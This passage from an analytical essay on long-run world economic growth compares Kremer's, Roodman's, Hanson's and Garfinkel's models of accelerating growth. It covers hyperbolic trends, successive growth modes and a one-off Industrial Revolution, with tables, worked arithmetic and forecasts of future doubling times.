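| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | none |

Kremer's ranking of five regions by technology matches their ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, came third. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles, and archaeological finds show that they had once made bone tools and lost the skill. Flinders Island came last, and its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area had no influence on technology, the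 four regions still inhabited in 1500 would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

Five regions are a very small sample, and they differ in more than size. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could advance technology regardless of the number of inventors. In a Malthusian world, population density should rise with technology, but Tasmania's density was not clearly different from mainland Australia's. Kremer attributes this to Australia's deserts.

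The numerical predictions fit less well than the ranking. For the Old World to get from the density of 10,000 BCE to 4.85 people per square kilometre, growth in the model must be about 3.35% a year per billion people, over six times the slope in Kremer's regression. The model then predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The results are extremely sensitive to the growth figure, because the formula puts the Old World of 1500 very close to the point where predicted density becomes infinite. Reducing the 3.35% by one part in a hundred cuts the predicted Old World density from 4.85 to 1.9. Kremer listed possible remedies, such as a larger starting population, and was surprised that so crude a model did as well as it did.

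The comparison is better evidence that more people produce more ideas than it is for a smooth trend, because it shows only where each region stood in 1500, not whether the leaders got there gradually or in jumps. Roodman considered fitting his model to each region separately to find out, but the Old World dominates the global total and the data for the Americas are too sparse.

### Adding chance to the trend

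Roodman's technical paper, written in 2020 and posted to a preprint server in May 2026, addresses a flaw in Kremer's statistics. Kremer's regression treats the growth rate in each period as the value the equation predicts plus an independent random error. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, a shock in one century changes that size and therefore growth in every later century.

Suppose an economy with B = 0.55 is growing at 0.1% a year when a plague destroys a third of output. Growth falls to 0.08%, and without further shocks, the time until output becomes infinite rises from about 1,820 years to 2,270. If a lucky run instead raised output by half, growth would rise to 0.125% and the time would fall to about 1,450 years. Random events can therefore move the whole take-off by centuries, but a regression that simply adds errors to each period captures only scatter around a fixed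 path.

Roodman's solution was to let chance act at every instant, with mathematics that economists developed for pricing stock options:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in world product over a tiny interval dt. The first term is the growth that depends on size. The second allows for steady losses, such as worn-out tools or forgotten knowledge, when δ is negative. In the third, dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down, and σ sets the typical size of these steps. Roodman chose this random term because it yields an exact formula for the probability of reaching any level of output by any date. He acknowledged that it might misstate how random history has been.

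Fitting the model means finding the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the actual series most probable, with the probability of each observation calculated from the one before it. Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE, well after the emergence of language, which he thinks changed how innovations spread. From 1950 he used one observation per decade, because short-term ups and downs in yearly figures can hide the long-run effect of size. He gave the earliest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

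The preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, half of the possible futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. For world product, estimates of B stayed between 0.43 and 0.63 under changes to the starting date, the spacing of modern data or the early figures. All of these results depend on the assumed form of the equation, so the small standard error is not evidence that one equation is right.

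For population, Roodman's estimate of B is only about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories with a known B, and the estimates from Kremer's method were nearly three times as scattered as those from his own. This favours Roodman's figure, but he generated the histories with his own model, which gave his method an advantage.

Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE many times. Some simulated worlds took off by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. Actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, as it should if output followed a single trend with random shocks.

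A harder test is to fit the model only to earlier data and compare its predictions with what came next. When the model was fitted to figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the growth before it. Three such results in a row are unlikely if the model is right, and growth since about 1960 has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

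### What Roodman takes the infinity to mean

Roodman thinks economists should hesitate before dismissing the model that predicts infinite output in 2047, because it is closely related to the standard theory of growth. He doesn't expect output to become infinite then or at any other time.

He gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles each of these inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then invest four times as much, so over the next generation each input gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth accelerates because investment improves technology as well as adding machines and workers.

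Textbook models avoid this with the assumption that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman thinks these models produce steady growth because that assumption builds it in. He accepts that income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, but he knows of no explanation for this steadiness as simple as the one for acceleration.

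Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that becomes important when growth is fast. The model holds investment rates fixed, for example, though people would surely change their behaviour in an economy growing that fast. It also ignores the time inventions take to spread, which would keep an economy from doubling every second. Allowing for such delays would replace infinity with a very large number. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to growth on that scale.

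A third omission is nature. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as the economy uses it. Output took off about a thousand years sooner, then fell to nearly zero once the resources were exhausted. He takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

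### Is one equation simpler, or too simple?

Much of the disagreement is about what to believe before looking at the ancient data, which may be too poor to settle the matter. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argued that a smooth trend should be favored at the outset because it has fewer free parameters than three joined exponential periods. Without its random component, Roodman's equation has three parameters (s, B and δ). Three exponential periods need five parameters, consisting of three growth rates and the two dates when growth changes.

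Extra parameters let a model fit a wider range of data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. Suppose each parameter has ten equally plausible values. Before anyone sees the data, a particular version of the three-parameter model has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a particular version of the five-parameter model 1 in 100,000. If one version of each fits well, the five-parameter version has to make the data 100 times as probable to end up as probable as the three-parameter version.

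Christiano added that people take the three-period model seriously mainly because they have always heard that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden breaks. He had also fitted curves to artificial data from smooth but noisy growth, and found that two unrelated exponentials often fit well, so apparent breaks can turn up where there are none. In his view, the reliable data, from 1500 onwards, show continuous acceleration, and three exponentials fit them very poorly.

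Garfinkel replied that we can't use the years after 1500 to choose between the two views. If the world went through one transition lasting a few centuries, the growth rate would rise throughout it, and the path need not look like neatly joined exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised Old World populations after 1500, an event unlikely to be repeated.

Garfinkel's main objection was that a single equation for twelve thousand years is implausible. Early farmers raised output by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draught animals, while modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. He would find it very surprising if one variable, some noise and a few constants could describe both. He also pointed out that growth rates now differ enormously between countries for reasons that have little to do with population, such as bad political institutions.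 He thought Kremer's theory could imply that the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE, had they been as numerous as people are today, would soon have been innovating faster than we do.

Roodman answered part of this by noting that "technology" in economic models includes institutions and culture, and that more people may mean more societies trying different arrangements. Christiano thought the long list of differences supported his own side, because many separate drivers of growth would normally change at different times and produce a gradual acceleration. A sudden break, he argued, requires some reason for them to change together. Garfinkel thought that they did change within the same few centuries, and that one can believe this without knowing why.

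Having fewer parameters favors the smooth trend, but only by a factor of 100 in the example above, and solid historical evidence of a sudden change could easily outweigh that. The advantage is smaller for a trend that needs modifications to fit the data. Nielsen's three hyperbolas, for instance, have at least as many parameters as three exponentials.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when what matters is whether it is above zero. Garfinkel agreed, though his own regression on population before 1700 could not rule out a B of zero. Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but he doubted that this would make another acceleration much less likely, since a history of sudden jumps is also a reason to expect another.

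## The case for a series of exponential growth modes

If growth has accelerated in jumps, past jumps are the natural guide to the size and timing of the next one. The economist Robin Hanson worked out what they imply in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first circulated in 1998 and revised several times in 2000. He modelled two million years of world product as a sequence of growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry.

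His series has 54 points. From 10,000 BCE onwards he used De Long's preferred estimates, including the fourfold adjustment for new goods. For earlier dates he had only two disputed figures, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The results below are from his May 2000 revision.

### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's simpler model treats world product as a sum of parts, each growing at its own constant rate from the start. Suppose one part starts at 1,000 and doubles every 1,000 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every 100 years. After 1,000 years they reach 2,000 and 1,024, and after another 200 years they reach about 2,300 and 4,100. Total growth stays slow until the fast part catches up, then speeds up.

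Four such parts gave a good fit.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | start of series | about 150 | 420-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 | 180-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 9-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | over 80-fold so far |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to animal evolution. After the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common in the fossil record, the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Hanson counted this brain growth as an earlier mode, though he admitted that it isn't obviously growth in world product.

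The sum of exponentials fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of this advantage comes from flexibility, because the sum has eight adjustable numbers (a growth rate and a starting size for each part), while a simple hyperbola has at most three.

Hanson had no good interpretation of the mode with the 58-year doubling time. He included it because a simple sum of three exponentials fit the data visibly worse. In such a sum, a fast exponential takes over quickly, whereas actual growth sped up over several centuries.

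### Why farming arrives sharply and industry smoothly

Hanson's alternative replaces the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for one another, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a sets how they interact. If a is 1, world product is the sum of the two modes. If a is very large, world product roughly equals the larger mode, so growth switches abruptly when y overtakes x. If a is below 1, the modes complement each other and the change is gradual. With this formula, three modes were enough to fit the data.

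| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in world product | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of series | about 150 | 480-fold | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 | 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140 | over 590-fold so far | 0.094 |

The growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). That weight rises from 10% to 90% while (y/x)^a grows 81-fold, which takes

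ln(81) / (a × difference between the two growth rates)

The transition to farming took about 2,400 years, and the transition to industry takes about 430, from roughly 1806 to 2234. Measured in each mode's own doubling times, however, the farming transition was much shorter, lasting less than three doublings compared with about 68 for industry. If a were equal to 1, industry would have taken over in 40 years.

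Hanson attributed the difference to competition for resources. Farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Better farming, by contrast, freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming in return.

How abrupt the shift to farming looks also depends on very few figures. Population grew only 0.0045% a year across the early gap between estimates in Kremer's table, so it had to double roughly every 980 years after that to reach 170 million by 1 CE. Any curve through those points must bend abruptly around 5000 BCE.

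Hanson later described the transition differently in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that his model made the two transitions similarly smooth, with growth accelerating from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. In support, he cited archaeological finds of early complex behaviour, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. A power of 0.094 would spread farming's arrival over some 60,000 years, but the fitted value is 2.4. The gradual version may be right about prehistory, but it differs from the model that fit the data.

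### An industrial revolution centred on 2020

In the CES fit, the industrial mode grows about 11% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and the old mode still makes up half of the mixture in 2020. Hanson acknowledged that "old" therefore can't simply mean farming, since it must include much of the modern economy.

The weights in the CES fit also imply a growth rate for each date, averaging about 5.2% a year from 2000 to 2019 and rising to 5.7% in 2026. Output in Roodman's series doubled in the 19 years to 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year, or 4.4% after adding 0.7 points for new kinds of goods. The IMF's forecast for 2026 is 3.8% with the same addition. Growth has not risen as the CES fit requires. The simple sum, which implies steady growth of 4.6%, has come closer.

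The sum also did better in Hanson's own test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The CES model predicted 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry around 2060. Hanson still preferred the CES model, whose total squared error on the full data was only 8.5% smaller. The choice between the two models greatly changes the forecast.

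### How the ancient rates enter the forecast

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. The next doubling time is then the current one divided by a past speed-up. If H, F and I are the doubling times of hunting, farming and industry, the two economic transitions give

- I² / F, if the next speed-up equals the one from farming to industry
- I × F / H, if it equals the one from hunting to farming

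If output grew more slowly in the farming era, the jump in growth rate from farming to industry was larger, which on its own implies a faster next growth mode. But the jump from hunting to farming was then smaller, because each jump is the new growth rate divided by the old one.

The table uses farming doubling times of 900 and 2,000 years and a hunting doubling time of 224,000 years. Both farming figures are defensible, since average growth from 1 to 1700 CE gives a doubling time of roughly 900 years and population growth from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE gives about 1,900. The lower rows replace Hanson's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years with the 19 years observed between 2000 and 2019.

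| Industry doubling time | Farming doubling time | Next doubling time, from farming-to-industry speed-up | Next doubling time, from hunting-to-farming speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 900 years | 16 days | 9 days |
| 6.3 years | 2,000 years | 7 days | 21 days |
| 19 years | 900 years | 147 days | 28 days |
| 19 years | 2,000 years | 66 days | 62 days |

Assuming a slower farming rate more than halves one forecast and more than doubles the other. The assumed rate changes the gap between the forecasts but not their geometric mean, because F cancels when the two formulas are multiplied. That mean is about 12 days in the upper rows and 64 days in the lower ones.

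The central forecast depends on the assumed growth rate of the hunting era. If the growth Hanson attributes to two million years took only 200,000, the hunting era's doubling time would be a tenth as long, and the forecast doubling time for the next growth mode would rise from nine days to three months.

The modern growth rate matters most. It adds little uncertainty to an ordinary acceleration ratio, but it affects a forecast of the next growth mode twice, because a faster industrial mode means both a faster starting point and a larger past speed-up. If the next speed-up is assumed to match the one that came with industry, tripling the industrial doubling time from 6.3 to 19 years makes the forecast doubling time nine times as long.

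### Why the forecast shrank from months to days

In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson wrote that the economy might move to a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he expected a doubling time of "weeks, not years" within the next century. The May revision gave 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The abstract of the later version says "days, not years", but cautions that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

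In March 2000, Hanson changed his forecast from months to weeks. New prehistoric data did not cause the change, because he introduced the revised population figures three weeks later, in his follow-up message of April. In the March message he described industry as complementing farming, so he had probably adopted the CES approach by then.

The arithmetic supports that explanation. The 1998 announcement described a current mode about a century old that doubled every 15 years, which matches the sum of exponentials. In the May 2000 revision, the sum still gives doubling times for the next mode of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, close to the original range. The two longest come from the small speed-ups before and after the unnamed 58-year mode. Removing that mode leaves a range of about three weeks to three months. Also cutting the industrial doubling time from 15 years to 6.3 reduces the range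 to 9 to 16 days.

The step from "weeks" to "days" was smaller, since 1.3 weeks is already nine days. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson gave a range of seven to sixteen days. The seven-day figure requires a roughly 300-fold speed-up. The essay's only speed-up that large is from the expansion of the universe, with distances between galaxies doubling every ten billion years, to the growth of animal brains, and it is hard to see why that ratio should apply to economies.

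The essay also gave a possible path for such a transition, with growth of 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines able to do almost every human task, because labour receives about 70% of world income and the number of machines could grow as fast as the economy needed. Finney asked how this fit with another essay, in which Hanson had argued that any single invention was unlikely to raise growth quickly because economies take a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. Hanson expected a fast transition because of the historical pattern, which rests on very few cases.

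### How much two transitions can show

Even if Hanson is right that every speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, the next one has only a one in three chance of falling between the two economic speed-ups. If animal brains count as a third case, the next speed-up has a one in two chance of falling within the range of all three. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

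The speed-ups also look consistent only in the CES fit, where they range from about 140 to 250, compared with 4 to 270 in the sum of exponentials. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky found Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess but saw no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern.

The evidence for the timing of the next mode is weaker still. In the CES model, if industry had lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson counted only the doublings of the dominant mode itself, the dates moved to 2067 and 2075.

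Defenders of growth modes have a better answer to the objection that their model dates industrialization too late. Industrialization began in Britain and the Netherlands and spread to the rest of Europe, then Japan, and later elsewhere. If each region switches quickly but at a different time, the world total rises slowly, and a model with a single transition for the whole world will date its midpoint far too late. These staggered transitions explain much of the smoothness in world growth, but probably not all of it. Britain's growth averaged about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% from then until the early twentieth century, so even there, growth did not jump straight to its modern rate.

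The defence also undermines the forecast that output will double within days in the next mode. If slow spread made the transition look smooth, the low CES power is not evidence that farming and industry complemented each other, and the 6.3-year doubling time is an artefact of fitting one curve to many regions. The observed 19 years would be a better estimate of industry's doubling time. According to the table above, output in the next mode would then double every one to five months, which is still very fast.

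Roodman objects that the model, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice. In the sum of exponentials, the industrial part would have been about 10^38 times smaller in 1 CE than in 1903, or far less than a billionth of a cent. Hanson did find a real example of something small that grew at the right pace. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. However, the model's industrial sector has no starting date, as journals do.

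Roodman also objects that the model makes growth depend on the date instead of the state of the economy. If a plague in 1350 had halved every part of world product, the parts would have kept their relative sizes, so in the model industry would still have overtaken farming in the same year. In Roodman's own equation, such a plague would delay the take-off. Hanson's explanation of the modes would also imply a delay, since he suggested that each one becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain scale, but his equations leave that out. A model that included scale would have to specify the threshold, and two transitions provide little data for estimating it.

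Roodman points out that an endless series of ever-faster modes would also end in a singularity, so replacing the smooth trend with modes does not avoid infinity. Suppose the next mode doubles output every two weeks, each mode lasts nine doublings, and each is 150 times as fast as the last. The next mode would last 18 weeks, the one after it about 20 hours, and the one after that eight minutes, so infinitely many modes would fit into little more than 18 weeks. Over the long run, Hanson's modes resemble hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of about 0.9, because the growth rate doubled 7.9 times after 8.9 doublings of output under hunting, and 7.2 times after 7.6 doublings under farming.

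Hanson did not expect the sequence of growth modes to continue forever. Even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings. He thought growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades after that.

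## The case for a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution

Garfinkel leans toward the view that growth sped up only once in recorded history, around the Industrial Revolution, because the process driving growth changed. On this view, earlier growth rates need not have trended upward. In the version he finds most likely, growth before industrialization surged and collapsed rather than holding steady rates, with a rough limit on how fast a farming economy could grow.

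If growth sped up only once, around the Industrial Revolution, the assumed ancient growth rate matters less, because it changes only the measured size of that one increase. A sustained rise in growth rates before about 1500 would count against a one-off transition, but a low average rate would not. The good fits of accelerating curves don't rule it out either, because Garfinkel found that a single lasting jump in the growth rate is enough to make the estimated B positive.

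He holds this view tentatively. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he called it at least roughly as plausible as a noisy accelerating trend and gave five reasons to take it seriously.

### Why Britain and not China?

The judgement of economic historians is one reason to favour a one-off transition. Garfinkel knew of no prominent historian who favours a single accelerating trend, though some growth theorists do. Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen both describe a break, but Mokyr emphasizes a new belief that science could improve human life, while Allen emphasizes wages and the price of coal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), written for the economics prize that Mokyr shared, also treats innovation as ancient but innovation-driven growth as recent.

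This agreement is better evidence about what happened in Britain than about ancient growth rates, for which historians have the same poor figures as everyone else. Garfinkel concedes that the historians' evidence is far from great and that they offer competing explanations.

Another reason to favor a one-off transition is that the Industrial Revolution happened in such a small place. If more people produce more ideas, China should have had a large advantage. It had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet historians typically find negligible technological progress there at the time. Garfinkel cites estimates in which China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. China's population still grew quickly, largely because new American crops grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. In world totals, that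 population growth looks like part of an acceleration leading up to industrialization.

Countries of similar size also grow at very different rates today. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and Garfinkel attributes the gap to institutions. If bad institutions can slow growth in one country now, other barriers might have slowed growth in every country before 1800, and removing those barriers would look like a jump in the growth rate.

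Neither comparison refutes Kremer, whose theory is about populations that share ideas. Britain could use Chinese inventions, and North Korea's stagnation reflects barriers to using ideas that already exist. The comparisons do show that population is a poor guide to where growth will take off.

### High wages and cheap coal

Allen explains how a transition could begin in one country. Garfinkel and *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson 2025) summarize his account, which starts with trade. English exports of woollen cloth expanded rapidly around 1600, as did trade with other continents, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Demand for workers in textiles and commerce pushed English wages unusually high. The English were also burning coal in place of wood, which supported a large mining industry and kept energy very cheap.

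Expensive labour and cheap fuel made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, such as the spinning jenny, and coal-burning machines, such as the steam engine. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate, which helped them develop these machines.

Wages and coal prices can confine invention to one country even if its results later spread everywhere. Suppose an early machine does the work of one labourer and burns ten tonnes of coal a year. In a country where a labourer costs £20 a year and coal costs £1 a tonne, the machine saves £10 a year, before the cost of building it. In a second country, where a labourer costs £10 and coal costs £2 a tonne, it loses £10 a year, so nobody there has reason to invent it, even with the same scientific knowledge. Once engineers in the first country have cut the machine's coal use to four tonnes, it costs £8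 a year to run in the second country and begins to pay there too.

In a Malthusian economy, population growth normally keeps labour cheap and removes the incentive to economise on it. England had escaped this once before, when real wages rose 161% between 1270 and 1440, a period in which plague killed much of the population. No industrial revolution followed, so high wages were evidently not enough. In Allen's account, industrialisation also required coal, and the combination of high wages and coal is so rare that it could well have occurred only once.

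In this account, the trade boom came well before the machines, which makes a sharp transition harder to defend. Christiano replied that if those earlier conditions had already brought a great acceleration, that acceleration was mostly what he wanted to forecast.

### Surges that faded

Long spells of prosperity had occurred before England's trade boom. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) found many "efflorescences", periods in which population, living standards and cities all grew and technology improved. His examples include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China. He objected to the usual picture of premodern economies as nearly stagnant apart from crises.

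In the estimates Garfinkel cites, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty (960–1279). It grew 0.35% a year, compared with about 0.2% for Europe between 1500 and 1700. China may have produced as much iron and steel around 1000 as Europe did in 1700, and its income per person was roughly what England's would be seven centuries later. The surge did not last, and Jones (1999) notes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that perhaps a third of China's people died in the Mongol invasions.

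Such a surge can last for centuries without any permanent change in how growth works. Bouscasse and colleagues found that doubling real incomes raised England's population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. In their model, productivity growth of 3% per decade is enough to keep wages indefinitely at about twice their level under stagnant productivity. If productivity stops growing, population catches up and wages drift back down over several centuries.

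Fast growth in one region, or even in the world for a century or two, is therefore weak evidence of a rising trend. But someone living in Britain in 1750 could reasonably have expected Britain's surge to fade too, so defenders of a one-off transition have to explain why it didn't. Goldstone defended a sudden, contingent jump around 1800. When a critic argued that so great a transformation must have had deep roots, he attributed the objection to "linear" thinking.

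### Land and muscle, then coal

Garfinkel thinks industrial growth lasted because it had different sources than earlier growth. He recalls that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, such as early-ripening rice from Champa in what is now Vietnam, and from terracing hills, draining marshes and widening markets, with better machines mattering less. Gains of this kind run out, because there are only so many marshes to drain. Modern growth depends far more on scientific research and on energy that doesn't have to be grown.

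Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, as food for people, feed for animals or firewood, so producing more energy took more land. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, in petajoules a year. The last two columns are calculated from these estimates.

| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share | Growth of total per year since previous date |
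|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% | – |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% | 1.6% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% | 2.5% |

Energy from sources other than coal grew only 2.5-fold in nearly three centuries, so Britain could not have industrialized without coal. But coal already supplied half of the total in 1700, before steam engines were in use. Coal use grew about 1.8% a year from 1560 to 1700 and 2.0% from 1700 to 1850, so much of the acceleration in total energy came from coal's rising share, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes similarly argued that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

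Fossil fuel also came too late to explain why world growth rose between 1500 and 1800. Garfinkel accepts this and attributes the earlier rise largely to American crops and expanding trade.

His remaining argument is that economists can write down models in which growth changes abruptly. Some of these models have a farming sector and an industrial one. Suppose farm workers earn 100 a year, and population growth keeps their income at that level. An industrial worker could produce only 50 at first, but industrial technology improves by 0.5% a year. For 139 years nobody uses it, so its progress doesn't affect measured output. Then industry can match farm pay and starts to expand. Because industry needs no land, extra workers don't reduce what each one produces. Growth in income per person therefore jumps from zero to 0.5% a year, even though technology improved at the same pace throughout.

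In other models, growth is slow until property is secure enough for people to invest, or until there is enough capital to make education worthwhile. Garfinkel doesn't necessarily believe any of these models. They show that a transition is possible in theory, but not that one occurred.

### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

England has unusually good early records, so Bouscasse and colleagues could look for the date when growth began. They measured productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Their main data are the wages of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices, and estimates of population, both averaged by decade.

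The simplest version of their method uses the equation

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly crowding on fixed land depresses wages. They estimated α from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave 0.70, so if population halves and productivity stays the same, wages should rise by 62%. Any movement in wages that population can't explain counts as a change in productivity.

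Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose substantially. Both changes then reversed, and by 1630 population and wages were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages both rose, which requires higher productivity.

The fuller versions add capital and then allow land to become less important after 1760, as coal replaced energy from plants. The table gives average productivity growth per decade.

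| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital and the falling importance of land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The last row is the preferred estimate, with 95% ranges of −1% to 1%, 1% to 4% and 3% to 8%. The start date is less certain than the table makes it look. In the simplest version, the probability that growth began is 59% before 1640 and 73% before 1680, although 1600 is also the most likely start date in the fuller versions.

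The finding of no growth before 1600 has changed less between drafts than the estimated growth rate after 1600. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) put that rate at 3% per decade, down from 4% in the first draft of their paper, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021). The published article gives 2%. Other researchers disagree more fundamentally. In Greg Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose 95% between 1500 and 1850.

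The falling importance of land is the best quantitative support here for a one-off change. In the estimates that include capital, α, which measures land's importance in production, falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860. In the long run of a Malthusian economy, population and output grow at the rate of productivity growth divided by α. Productivity growth of 2% per decade with the old α therefore gives output growth of 3.7% per decade, while productivity growth of 5% with the new α gives 17%. Faster productivity growth accounts for a factor of 2.5 in that increase, and the change in α for a further 1.9. The English economy was still adjusting in 1860, so these aren't its actual growth rates, but they show how a fall in α can accelerate output without any increase in the flow of ideas. Land's importance can't fall below zero, so this source of acceleration eventually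 runs out.

The results fit Kremer's accelerating trend less well, though they don't exclude it. Kremer's slope of about half a percentage point of growth per billion people, multiplied by an α of 0.54, implies productivity growth of about 1.1% per decade between 1250 and 1600 and 1.9% between 1600 and 1800. The 1.9% figure is very close to the English estimate, but 1.1% is at the upper edge of the range for a period when the best estimate is zero. Bouscasse and colleagues make a less demanding comparison, using the actual growth of world population from 1200 to 1500, a period that included the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. It implies productivity growth of 0.4% per decade, which is well within the range for the simplest version, so their data can't distinguish growth that slow from none.

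England also had only about 6 million people in 1740, less than 1% of the world total, so a change there would hardly have affected world product for generations. World population was already growing about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, before English productivity started to rise. England's record covers only the first country to industrialize, where a break is most likely to appear, and can't establish whether productivity elsewhere had been rising slowly for millennia. And because productivity in these estimates includes the effects of trade and colonial exploitation, part of the growth after 1600 may have come at other countries' expense.

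### Can an accelerating trend allow for accidents?

In Allen's account, trade raised wages, high wages encouraged the use of machines, and the machines made coal more valuable. This partly answers Christiano's question of why so many separate causes changed together. Garfinkel argued that historians often link the causes in a chain reaction like this, though he never found their diagrams entirely satisfying. The English evidence suggests that the chain took at least two centuries, so the change was abrupt compared with twelve thousand years of farming, even though it would have seemed gradual to people at the time.

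Roodman answered that Kremer's "technology" already includes institutions. This did not persuade Garfinkel, who doubted that institutions accumulate as inventions do and thought deeper structural forces usually shaped them. The broad definition also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cause of the Industrial Revolution is compatible with Kremer's model if secure property rights or a new attitude to science counts as technology.

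The location of the revolution is less of a problem for a trend with random shocks. Christiano put the noise in such models at around 500 years, so Britain's lead over China could be an accident. He expected that China would probably have industrialized within a few centuries. Garfinkel recalled that growth took off before 1 CE in about a quarter of Roodman's simulated histories. Another participant pointed out that the timing of electricity and computers also looks accidental, yet growth since the Industrial Revolution has been remarkably steady.

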